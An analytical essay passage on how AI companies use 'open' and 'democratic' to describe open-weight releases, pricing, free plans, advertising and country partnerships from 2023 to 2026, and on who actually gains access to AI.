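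Meta removed that ban a year later, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows by comparing the two texts. This was a real gain for developers, though the naming rule meant that their models' names would advertise Meta's. Rivalry does less to explain the European exclusion in *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Legal caution is a more likely reason, since a company's legal duties in Europe depend partly on how it releases a model.

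### Zuckerberg's case for open models

On 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He described the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, as the first open-source model at the frontier. Strictly speaking, it was open-weight rather than open-source, because Meta withheld the training data and restricted use.

Zuckerberg began with what developers would gain. They could train the model further on their own data and keep sensitive material on their own machines. They would not depend on a supplier that might change its model, prices or terms without notice, and they could run Llama for about half the cost of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. This is the most convincing part of the letter, since nearly all of these gains follow from having the weights. The cost estimate is less general, because a company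 with its own machines pays for them even when they are idle, while an API customer pays only for what it uses.

He argued that open models would spread AI's benefits more widely and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also argued that they would be safer, because more people could inspect them for accidental faults, and large institutions with plenty of computing power could use them to defend against individuals and small groups. He thought keeping the weights secret would not stop China from getting them, because its spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

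The defence argument works fairly well for spam, which Meta filters with far more computing power than any spammer has. It works less well for a biological attack, because a better model does not let a hospital produce a vaccine overnight. The argument about theft also only partly supports Zuckerberg's case. A government with skilled spies may get the weights whether or not they are published, but most criminals cannot steal them from a well-guarded company, and publishing gives those criminals a free copy.

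Zuckerberg was open about how Meta would benefit. He complained that Apple's rules and fees had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want a rival to control the AI that Meta's apps would need. If many developers adopted Llama, they would produce tools and improvements that Meta could use. He said Meta had already saved billions of dollars by sharing its server designs with the industry, because other firms adopted them. Meta also did not make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them would not undercut its revenue. He added that giving away any one model would not lose Meta much of an advantage, because competition was so close.

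These reasons could stop applying. If Meta started selling access to its models, or trained one well ahead of its rivals', the last two would become reasons to keep its models closed. The letter also gave developers no say in what Meta would build or whether it would publish the next version. It made a strong case for democratising development and use, but Zuckerberg's claim about power depended on Meta still finding openness worthwhile.

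### Why giving a model away can pay

A free model can increase a company's profits if the company sells something that people use alongside it. Economists call such products complements. When printers become cheaper, for example, people buy more ink.

Suppose two hypothetical companies have each trained a model and must decide whether to publish its weights. The training cost is the same either way, because the models already exist. The first company earns $100 billion a year from advertising and spends $8 billion running AI in its apps. The second makes its money by selling access to its model, which costs $3 billion a year to run.

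| Yearly effect of publishing | Advertising company | Model seller |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of access lost to other hosts | −$0.4 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| Savings if outside programmers make the model 10% cheaper to run | +$0.8 billion | +$0.3 billion |
| Extra revenue if cheap AI helps small businesses make more adverts and sales rise by 0.5% | +$0.5 billion | None |
| Total | +$0.9 billion | −$1.7 billion |

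The advertising company gains from publishing and the model seller loses, even though the two are equally generous. The advertising company could also decide against publishing a later model, even if its values stayed the same. If its next model could earn $1.5 billion a year from selling access, publishing it would cost the company $0.2 billion overall.

Meta reasoned similarly. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so outsiders who made the models 10% more efficient would save it billions. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne et al., 2025) quotes his remark that wider use makes the "flywheel" spin faster for Llama. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Robison that a capable free model also made it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price.

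Stability AI gave away its main product, an image model, and had no other large business to rely on. The model was extremely popular, but other firms could offer it without paying to develop it. Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024, when the company was short of money. Poor management may also have contributed to the shortage, so this one case can't establish how much giving the model away hurt the company.

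### The cost of "anyone can run it"

Developers commonly store each of a large model's parameters in 16 bits, but they can save memory by rounding the numbers so that each takes only 4, usually with some loss of quality. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how the programmer Georgi Gerganov used this method in llama.cpp, a free program he started in March 2023 to run LLaMA on ordinary computers. Four bits is half a byte, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 3.5 GB, which fits in the memory of many laptops.

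At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 GB. A common type of data-centre chip holds 80 GB, so the weights alone need at least seven chips. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is processing and the number of users. Seven chips would leave 60 GB for this, while the eight in a typical server would leave 140 GB. Assuming a round $25,000 per chip, eight would cost $200,000, not including the rest of the server or the electricity. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2,000 GB and need 25 chips.

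Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word. This reduces the computation required but not the memory, because the next word may need different parameters.

Anyone can run the small models, but many people lack the means to run the largest ones, even though they are allowed to. Renting server capacity helps a great deal, because hosts spread the cost of a server over many customers. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named computing and infrastructure costs as a challenge. That was the most common answer, followed by security and compliance concerns at 26%. Because the survey covered developers, it probably understates the difficulty for people who gave up before becoming one.

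### Does openness spread power?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West think people arguing about openness usually pay too little attention to the data, labour and computing power needed to train models. In *Open (for Business)* (2023), they argued that companies often use "open" as an aspiration or a marketing term, without describing what outsiders can do. The AI Now Institute, where West works, had objected in 2021 that a public research computer might enrich the big cloud companies. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) applied similar reasoning to published models. It argued that even the most open model leaves the resources for training the next one with a few firms. Those firms often rent out the machines that run the model, and they control the apps and cloud services through which most people would use it.

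This is a serious objection to the claim that publishing weights breaks up concentrated power, because a company that builds a product on Llama still depends on Meta to train a successor. The objection is weaker against the claim that open weights help people. A hospital that could never train a model can still run one on its own server, keep its patients' records there, and go on using the model after the developer stops supporting it.

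To argue for open models, Mozilla gives examples such as a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a small model that runs on a phone without a signal. Some open developers have also trained models without depending on a big company, as BigScience did with a public supercomputer.

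People who run a model at home still depend on others in some ways. Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp between March 2023 and March 2026. Individuals without a known company affiliation made about 65% of the changes in the earliest quarters but only about 30% by 2026, as chip makers, model developers and the project's core team did more. About 800 changes supported Nvidia's chips, nearly twice as many as for Apple's, the next most common. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Lee and colleagues see power moving to new bottlenecks, which seems a fair reading. But a count of changes measures work rather than control, and companies' contributions also let the program run on more kinds of device. Since anyone may copy and alter llama.cpp, its users can leave more easily than customers of a closed API.

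Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including volunteer groups, research institutes, start-ups and large technology companies. Their motives ranged from democratising access and promoting open science to supporting a regional AI industry and covering neglected languages. Linåker and colleagues also note that the volunteer groups EleutherAI and BigScience have written about transparency, academic freedom and public benefit. These are stated motives, and a group may also want grants or recognition. Even so, a free copy of Llama would satisfy few of these motives. A research group that wants to know how training data affects a model needs the data, and speakers of a neglected language need a model trained on it.

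Some developers do not want everything to be open. The licence for the Māori speech models keeps the recordings under the control of the communities that provided them. The people recorded have more say over the project than Llama's users have over Llama, even though the project would rank lower on how much it publishes.

Most prominent developers withhold their data for other reasons, such as copyright disputes and competition. In August 2026 Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe needed to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The count covers only well-known releases, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for publishing its weights, data and training code. Still, the finding supports Widder and colleagues' complaint about the word "open". The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* acknowledges that a standard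 licence does not solve the problem by itself. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had a licence approved by the Initiative, but such a licence covers the terms of use and does not guarantee that others can study how the model was made.

Independent builders also have difficulty funding their work. Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. This is partly good news, because it means users pay little. But it also suggests that builders without a grant or another business will struggle to fund their next model from sales of the last one.

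### Marginal risk as an answer to misuse

By 2024 the main reply to fears of misuse was to ask how much a release would add to existing dangers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added danger marginal risk. They compare an open model with closed models and with older technology such as search engines, because a model that gives instructions anyone can find in a library adds little risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, sets out their method in six steps. The senators' example of a false plea from a son can illustrate these steps.

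1. Specify the threat. Here, a fraudster sends messages to parents while posing as their child.
2. Assess the risk without open models. Fraudsters already write these messages themselves or trick a closed chatbot into helping.
3. Assess the existing defences, such as phone companies that block bulk messages, banks that delay unusual payments and parents who ring their children to check.
4. Look for evidence of the marginal risk. An open model might let one person write to thousands of parents, each in their own language and with personal details.
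5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. Bank checks would still work, because they depend on the payment and not on how well someone wrote the message. A parent's suspicion of bad spelling would not.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how many fraudsters lack only the writing skill.

Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the earlier research on misuse had skipped some of these steps. For instance, a study might show that a model could help with a bioweapon without checking how much help the internet already provided. They concluded that the research was insufficient to establish whether the marginal risk was large or small in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also used the idea of marginal risk in a July 2024 report, which recommended that the government watch for evidence of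 danger instead of restricting open weights at that point.

The test is better than a list of bad things a model can do. But like OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, it can let small increases in risk build up unnoticed. Each published model becomes part of the existing technology with which the next company compares its own. A regulator could reduce the problem by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022.

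The test also has a timing problem, because evidence of real misuse arrives after release, when nobody can recall the weights, and people may later find ways to get more out of the same model. If researchers cannot measure the risk, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Companies that want to publish want their critics to prove harm, while the critics want the companies to prove safety. The choice seems to depend on how bad the worst plausible outcome is, so it makes sense to require less evidence to restrict a model that might help someone cause a pandemic than one that might write spam.

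### 2025: OpenAI turns towards open weights and Meta hesitates

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem step by step before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek's licence let anyone use R1, change it, or distil it by training other models on its outputs.

DeepSeek's position in the market explains much of that generosity. Many foreign companies would not send their data to servers in China, but they could run R1 on their own. American export controls also limited DeepSeek's supply of chips, and people who downloaded the model provided their own computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said in a 2024 interview that openness earned respect and attracted talented staff. In 2016, OpenAI's founders had privately given a similar reason for sharing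 their research. The hedge fund's backing may have mattered too, because it let DeepSeek publish its best work without needing to charge for it immediately.

Eleven days after R1 appeared, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing weights. Altman replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority. The timing points strongly to competition, because customers could now get a comparable model for free. Altman may also have changed his mind on the merits, as powerful models had been available to download for two years without the disasters some people feared, but that evidence had built up gradually and does not explain why he spoke that week.

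On 23 July, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which left the choice of open or closed release to developers but promised to create a supportive environment for open models. The administration said that open models helped start-ups, as well as businesses and agencies that could not send sensitive data to a vendor. It also wanted American models, founded on American values, to become the standard in business and research around the world. Among other measures, it proposed making the National AI Research Resource, the public computer that academics had sought in 2021, permanent.

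Market position explains a government's support less directly, because a government does not sell models. Rivalry with China was an obvious motive, and R1 had made it urgent. But the Biden administration had already declined to recommend restrictions in its report six months before R1 appeared, so American officials also had other reasons. The plan did not give the public a say over any model, so "democratic" in this debate increasingly meant that a model came from a democracy.

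OpenAI used the word in that sense in August, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI said in its announcement that American open models would help to expand "democratic AI rails". The larger model had about 117 billion parameters, and OpenAI stored most of them in roughly 4 bits each so that the model would fit on one 80 GB chip. The smaller one could run on a good laptop. Linåker and colleagues note that OpenAI had long opposed open-sourcing its leading models. It kept its leading model closed this time too, launching the more capable GPT-5 two days later only through its app and API.

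Releasing a model one step below the best paid product makes commercial sense because it draws developers away from Chinese models and towards OpenAI's tools without giving away what most customers pay for. It also makes sense for safety. OpenAI had delayed the release for further tests, in which its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The altered model remained weaker than OpenAI's own closed model o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. This was a more demanding version of the marginal-risk test because it allowed for what a hostile user might do after downloading the model. The result supports the decision to publish gpt-oss but cannot show whether OpenAI would have published it without R1.

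Meta, by contrast, was becoming more cautious about openness. On 30 July, a week after the Action Plan, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, saw this as a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back its openness.

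By mid-2025, Meta had less reason to give its models away. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers in April, and Chinese open models had taken much of their attention, so being the default free model was worth less. Meta had also just spent more than $14 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead a new laboratory. If that laboratory built an exceptional model, Meta would have more to lose by giving it away.

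Safety had been part of Meta's stated policy well before Llama 4 failed, though. Zuckerberg told Patel in April 2024 that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and release seemed irresponsible. In February 2025, when Llama was still the best-known open family in the West, Meta published a framework describing cyber and biological threats that would lead it to withhold a model. Zuckerberg was therefore invoking an existing exception, but he did so when Meta had no model close to triggering it, and shortly after openness had become less useful to the company. Market position explains that timing better than new evidence of danger, since his post did not offer any.

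## 2025 and 2026: free and cheap hosted AI, and whom it reached

While Meta was reconsidering free downloads, OpenAI was cutting the price of models it hosted itself. On 19 August 2025, two weeks after releasing gpt-oss, it launched a subscription in India called ChatGPT Go for 399 rupees (about $4.60) a month. ChatGPT Plus, its main paid plan, cost 1,999 rupees a month there. Go allowed ten times as many messages, file uploads and generated images as the free plan. That November, OpenAI began giving a free year of Go to people in India who signed up during a promotion.

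Its rivals made similarly generous offers. The mobile network Airtel had been offering customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search service, since July. In October, Google and the network Reliance Jio announced 18 free months of a paid plan for Google's chatbot, Gemini. Many people who would never have paid $20 a month got better tools this way. The companies got a chance to get people used to their products in one of the world's largest internet markets before charging them.

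OpenAI had launched its Go plan in 171 countries by 16 January 2026, when it brought the plan to the United States for $8 a month. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, wrote that who gets access to powerful AI will shape whether it "expands opportunity or reinforces the same divides".

### What free users get

By late 2026, ChatGPT's plans for individuals differed mainly in which model they offered and how much demanding work they allowed.

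| Plan | US price per month | Main chat model from October 2026 | Limits | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Unlimited everyday text chats; separate caps on file uploads, images, voice and data analysis | In many countries |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | As for Free, with higher caps on uploads, images and data analysis, and longer memory | In many countries |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | More use of research, coding and office agents | None |
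| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol, with extra "Pro" models | Larger allowances, and the fastest service at $500 | None |

The Go and Plus prices come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, the Pro prices from its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and the information about the models from News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026).

Until August 2026, ChatGPT limited how many messages free users could send every five hours and gave Go and Plus users 160 every three hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Free users now get unlimited everyday text chats, subject only to safeguards against abuse, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Someone who wants help with a letter or homework can use the free plan almost as much as they like.

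Free users get a weaker model, though. GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest of three sizes, below Sol and the flagship, Astra. The Decoder, a technology news site, criticised the same arrangement in the previous generation. Its article *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* noted that a new "Think" button let free users make Luna reason for longer but did not switch them to a stronger model. A year earlier, free users had received a small allowance of GPT-5's best reasoning. OpenAI replied that it was inaccurate to describe free users as restricted to a weaker experience, because Luna was better than the free model it replaced.

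Both points are true, and OpenAI's own test gives some idea of the gap. On questions about finance, medicine and law, the share of answers with at least one factual error was 62% lower with Luna and 68% lower with Sol than with the old free model. For every 100 faulty answers from the old model, Luna would give 38 and Sol 32, so a free user would get a faulty answer about a fifth more often than a subscriber. The difference is modest for everyday questions but probably larger for long research or programming tasks, where Sol's extra ability matters most and free users have tighter limits.

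### What $20 a month costs in three countries

A $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year, and an $8-a-month plan costs $96. The table compares these annual prices with national income per person, using rounded World Bank figures for 2024.

| Country | Income per person | Plus, share of a year's income | Go at $8, share of a year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $85,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Brazil | $10,000 | 2.4% | 1.0% |
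| Rwanda | $1,000 | 24% | 9.6% |

An American who spent the same share of income as a Rwandan Plus subscriber would pay about $20,000 a year. The comparison is rough because it uses gross domestic product per person as income, which includes company profits and is usually higher than what a typical person earns. For most people, a subscription would therefore take a larger share of income than the table suggests. The few Rwandans who subscribe probably earn far more than the average.

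Local pricing makes subscriptions more affordable. At 399 rupees a month, ChatGPT Go cost about 2% of income per person in India, compared with 3.6% at the American price. But OpenAI adjusts the price only in some markets. Even a free plan requires a phone or computer and an internet connection, and more than 2 billion people are still offline.

### How lower prices are meant to pay for themselves

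In July 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, explained the business reasoning in *Building abundant intelligence*, describing a cycle in which access and revenue grow together.

1. OpenAI makes its models cheaper to run. By its account, GPT-5.6 Sol helped to rewrite the software that serves its models, which cut the cost of serving them by 20%.
2. It lowers prices, so customers use AI for work that was not worth the cost before.
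3. Wider use brings in revenue. It also shows OpenAI where its products fail and how much computing power it will need.
4. OpenAI spends the money on research and data centres, which produce better and cheaper models, and the cycle starts again.

The day before Friar's post, OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% for programmers using the API. The new price per million tokens (short pieces of text) was $0.20 for text sent to the model and $1.20 for text it writes. Less than two months later, its successor cost $0.10 and $0.50, Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*.

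A small company's tutoring app might answer a million questions a month, each using 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. Its monthly bill would have been $5,000 before the July cut, $1,000 in August and $450 with the new model. A charity could afford that, and the company could stop charging pupils. At this stage of the cycle, OpenAI's interests match its users' almost completely.

Revenue is less closely tied to use for subscriptions, because subscribers pay nothing extra when they use more. Huxiu's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026) gives an estimate that someone who uses everything in a $200 Pro plan may cost OpenAI more than $4,000 a month. OpenAI therefore has a reason to limit heavy use. From December 2026, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers will have a single allowance for advanced chat, office agents and the programming tool Codex, and OpenAI has acknowledged that heavy users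 may run out sooner.

Savings from more efficient models do not always reach subscribers. In September 2026, OpenAI reduced the allowance for new $200 subscriptions "to reflect our increasingly efficient models" and left the price unchanged. Customers may lose little if the new models need less of the allowance for the same job. Still, OpenAI lowered prices for API customers when its models became more efficient, and it did not do so for these subscribers. Competition may explain the difference, because API customers can often switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code.

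Friar reported, as evidence that people come to value ChatGPT, that they send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. The increase could reflect growing usefulness, but if the figure covers only people who stayed, it could also arise partly because those who found ChatGPT useless had left.

### Advertising, data and dependence

OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and shows them only to Free and Go users. By 31 August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads covered 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) linked the expansion to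 OpenAI's need for revenue before a possible stock-market listing.

For a service with more than a billion weekly users, $1 billion a year in advertising revenue is less than a dollar per user. At GPT-6 Luna's price, a dollar would pay for about 2,200 of the tutoring company's questions, or six a day for a year. Advertising may therefore come close to covering the cost of simple text chats, which would help explain why OpenAI could make them unlimited on the free plan. It would not cover many images or long research tasks, which still have caps.

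So OpenAI's claim that advertising widens access is credible. But advertisers pay to influence what people buy, and people often ask ChatGPT for impartial advice on what to buy. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out rules to address this conflict: advertisements run on a separate system and do not influence answers. Advertisers see totals such as clicks but never the chats, and no advertisement may appear near a conversation about health or politics. The system chooses each advertisement based partly on the current conversation, and also on past chats and stored memories if the user has left personalisation on.

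These are stronger protections than many websites offer, but OpenAI both wrote and enforces them. Outsiders could check for bias by putting the same questions to accounts with and without advertisements, but they could not easily tell whether OpenAI had trained the model to promote shopping slightly more to all users. There is no evidence that it has. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, though its advertising income will tend to rise when people spend longer there.

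Free users can turn off advertisements, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image creation. Plus subscribers see no advertisements and keep the tools, while people who cannot pay have to choose one or the other, even though the policy is meant to reduce divides.

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, promised in February 2026 to keep advertising out of it, arguing that advertisements do not belong in conversations that are often personal. Altman replied that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who could not pay. This was unfair, since Claude also has a free plan, but Altman was right that somebody has to pay for free use. Without advertisers, subscribers and investors must pay for it, and they may not fund as much.

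OpenAI also benefits from Free and Go users' conversations, which it may use to train models unless the user opts out, according to its *What is ChatGPT Go?* Users get better models in return, which is a reasonable exchange for many of them. But few people change default settings, and those whose conversations are used have no claim on the revenue from the improved models.

People also become harder for competitors to satisfy as an assistant learns about them. In September, Friar (2026) looked forward in *The Work Now Within Reach* to products that "get to know you better as a person". An assistant that remembers someone's job, family and unfinished projects is more useful, but switching to a competitor's means explaining all of that again. This makes it harder to leave if OpenAI changes the model, the limits or the price.

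### AI "as a right", and what governments were offered

A week after Go's launch in India, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, argued in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025) that access to AI should be a right. He compared AI to electricity and clean water and said nobody should be "locked out of modern life" because they could not afford it. He meant a right to useful, free tools, such as the free plan that most of OpenAI's users already had, rather than "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems".

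A right normally gives somebody else a duty, and Lehane assigned most of the duties to governments. He wanted them to teach people to use AI, adopt it in public services, open their data and approve power stations and data centres faster. Nearly all of these measures would help OpenAI, and many would also help the public. Lehane also wanted people to be able to move their data and preferences to a rival service, which would limit OpenAI's hold over its own users as well as Google's. But he did not propose requiring OpenAI to keep its free plan or maintain a minimum quality. Without such a requirement, free access remains a commercial offer that the company can change.

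Lehane kept using the idea. Transformer's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* describes an "AI populist" agenda from January 2026 that calls AI "a basic right". By May he was also warning, in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), that bad politics could crush AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they create, as Alaska does with its oil and gas revenue. Sharing wealth this way would democratise profits, which free access does not, though he presented it partly as a way for the companies to protect themselves. He also said that AI companies needed light regulation and government contracts, while governments needed AI systems.

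OpenAI had been seeking such partnerships since May 2025 through its OpenAI for Countries programme. The company offered to help governments build data centres in their own countries, provide versions of ChatGPT suited to local languages and public services, and set up funds for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project. OpenAI described the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI" and offer an alternative to authoritarian versions.

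The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies without competitive national elections, where OpenAI and other companies planned a large computing site. A local data centre can make AI faster for residents and keep sensitive records in the country, but it does not give citizens a say in how the government or OpenAI uses it. "Democratic" again referred only to the supplier's home country.

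Public institutions also received cheap or free access. Estonia arranged for tenth- and eleventh-grade students to get an educational version of ChatGPT from September 2025. American federal agencies could buy the business version for $1 per agency for a year, and OpenAI made a version for American schoolteachers free until June 2027. OpenAI's *From Capability to Utility* announced free access to frontier models through 2027 for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions, far more than the few places OpenAI offered academics when it launched the GPT-3 API. Most of these offers have an end date. By the time they expire, teachers will have planned lessons around the product and agencies will have adapted their procedures to it, so they will find it harder to refuse the full price.

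At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments used "democratising" to mean something closer to developing AI than to using it. India had set up seven working groups to prepare for the summit, including one on "Democratizing AI Resources". Its aim was to give countries outside the small group of AI leaders the computing power, data sets and models to build systems for their own languages and needs. India's own national programme rented out more than 38,000 processors to start-ups and researchers at a subsidised rate of about 65 rupees an hour.

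Almost 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It referred to a voluntary "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", which did not oblige countries to share processors or companies to share models. That week, OpenAI also announced a plan with the Tata Group for data centres in India. The deal would give India domestic capacity, but running OpenAI's models there would not by itself enable India to build a competitor.

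### Where the users are

By October 2026, more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, about one in seven people alive. Around the time of the Delhi summit, Altman had put the number in India at 100 million, more than in any country except the United States. That was only about 7% of India's population.

Three companies have published more detailed studies of who uses AI. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Anthropic publishes an *Economic Index* based on use of Claude, and Microsoft estimates use of all generative AI products in its diffusion reports. Each method has gaps, especially in what it shows about poorer users.

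| Study | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, September 2025 | Account data, and about a million ChatGPT conversations that software sorted by topic without people reading them | Business and school accounts, under-18s, people who opted out of training, and users' own incomes |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | A million Claude conversations from one week in August, by country | People who use other products, and countries where Claude is unavailable, such as China; heavy users count many times |
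| Microsoft, January 2026 | The share of working-age people who used any generative AI product, estimated from activity on Microsoft's systems | People who use only phones, whom Microsoft has to estimate; someone who tried AI once counts as much as a daily user |

In all three, use is higher in richer countries. Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude conversations with its share of the world's working-age people. The first share was more than four times the second in Singapore, but only about a quarter of it in India and a fifth in Nigeria. Across countries, 1% higher income per person went with 0.7% more use per person, so a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so these gaps may be wider than those for AI in general.

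Microsoft's estimates cover more products and show a smaller but still large gap. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The figures for the first half of the year were 22.9% and 13.1%, so the gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points.

OpenAI has emphasised growth instead. According to its study, the number of ChatGPT users was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest by May 2025. Both this and Microsoft's result can be true. If use doubles from 2% to 4% in a poor country and rises by a quarter from 40% to 50% in a rich one, it has grown four times as fast in the poor country, yet the gap has widened from 38 percentage points to 46. The two companies also measured different products in different months. Free plans have clearly brought in many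 people in poorer countries, but the data do not show those countries catching up.

The gap between men and women has closed faster. In ChatGPT's first months, about a fifth of users whose first names suggested a gender had typically feminine names. By June 2025 just over half did, and OpenAI's *The participation economy* later put women's share at 53%. Guessing gender from names is unreliable for any one person and works better in some languages than others, but errors in the method are unlikely to explain such a large change.

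Most people with a personal ChatGPT account use it outside work. Chatterji and colleagues found that the work-related share of messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, though the number of work messages more than tripled because total use grew so quickly. Their study leaves out employers' accounts, where use for work is concentrated, and this omission matters more as businesses adopt ChatGPT. Friar counted 2.5 million business customers in September 2026, but a business with one subscriber may count as much as one with 50,000, so that total is little guide to how many workers use ChatGPT or what they gain.

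OpenAI accepts that reach is an incomplete measure. *The participation economy* says that access alone will not broaden economic opportunity, because most people get much less value from AI than it could provide. Weekly user counts don't distinguish a farmer who asks one question a week from an engineer who runs agents all day.

### More users earning under $100,000 than over

In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) cited its user base as proof of its commitment to access. It said that more of its users earned under $100,000 than above that amount, and that this matched the pattern of the global workforce. The agenda gives no percentages and does not explain how OpenAI knew what its users earned.

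The claim that OpenAI has more users earning below $100,000 a year than above it is almost certainly true, but this is unsurprising because most adults in the world earn less than that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so paying $100,000 each to 1.2 billion people would leave nothing for nearly four-fifths of the world's adults. Real incomes are not distributed like that, so the share of adults earning less than $100,000 must be far higher, and is well over 90%. The claim requires only that more than half of OpenAI's users earn less than that amount.

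The benchmark is lower in the United States, where about four in five workers earn less than $100,000. Suppose that 60% of ChatGPT's employed American users earned less than that and 40% earned more. OpenAI's statement would be correct, yet the higher earners would be about 2.7 times as likely to use ChatGPT as other workers. With a split of 51% to 49%, they would be nearly four times as likely.

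OpenAI may have meant household income. The American benchmark would then be a little under 60%, and a bare majority of users would be closer to the share in the population. But the comparison with a global workforce would make no sense, because workforce figures count individuals. The true split might be very favourable to OpenAI, since a free service with more than a billion weekly users must include many people on low incomes. OpenAI could show this by publishing the share of users in each income band for each country, along with how often they use ChatGPT and which plan they are on.

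## Spring 2026: OpenAI's argument for putting AI in everyone's hands

In spring 2026, OpenAI published its fullest case for giving powerful AI to as many people as possible. On 26 April, Altman set out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Six weeks later, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, added a plan with three goals in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wanted to build AI that can do AI research, to speed up economic growth while sharing the gains, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

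The two documents also served the company's interests. The Decoder read the April principles as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions, and probably as an indirect answer to criticism of its Pentagon deal. Inside Philanthropy reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June, the same month as the plan, to go public. The argument could still be right, and readers can test its four premises separately.

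1. Either a few companies will hold the power that comes with advanced AI, or many people will.
2. Giving people AI gives them power.
3. A society in which many people hold power copes better with shocks, including the ones AI causes.
4. Giving everyone advanced AI requires a vast amount of cheap computing capacity.

If all four are true, OpenAI should build that capacity and sell or give AI to everyone. Altman and Pachocki do not lay the argument out in this order, and they mostly take for granted that having AI gives people power.

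### A few companies or many people

Altman contrasts a future in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". The first future is a real danger, because a company that built such a system and kept it for itself could out-invent and outcompete everyone else. Selling access to the public is clearly better than that.

But there are other possibilities. A government could hold the power. Altman and Pachocki partly addressed this omission in June by adding governments and individuals to the list of those who might concentrate it. Public laboratories could build the systems, or private companies could run them under rules set by a legislature. Both of Altman's outcomes could also happen together, with billions of people using AI that a few companies control, as with the imaginary company Larkfield, which has a billion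 users and gives outsiders no say in its rules.

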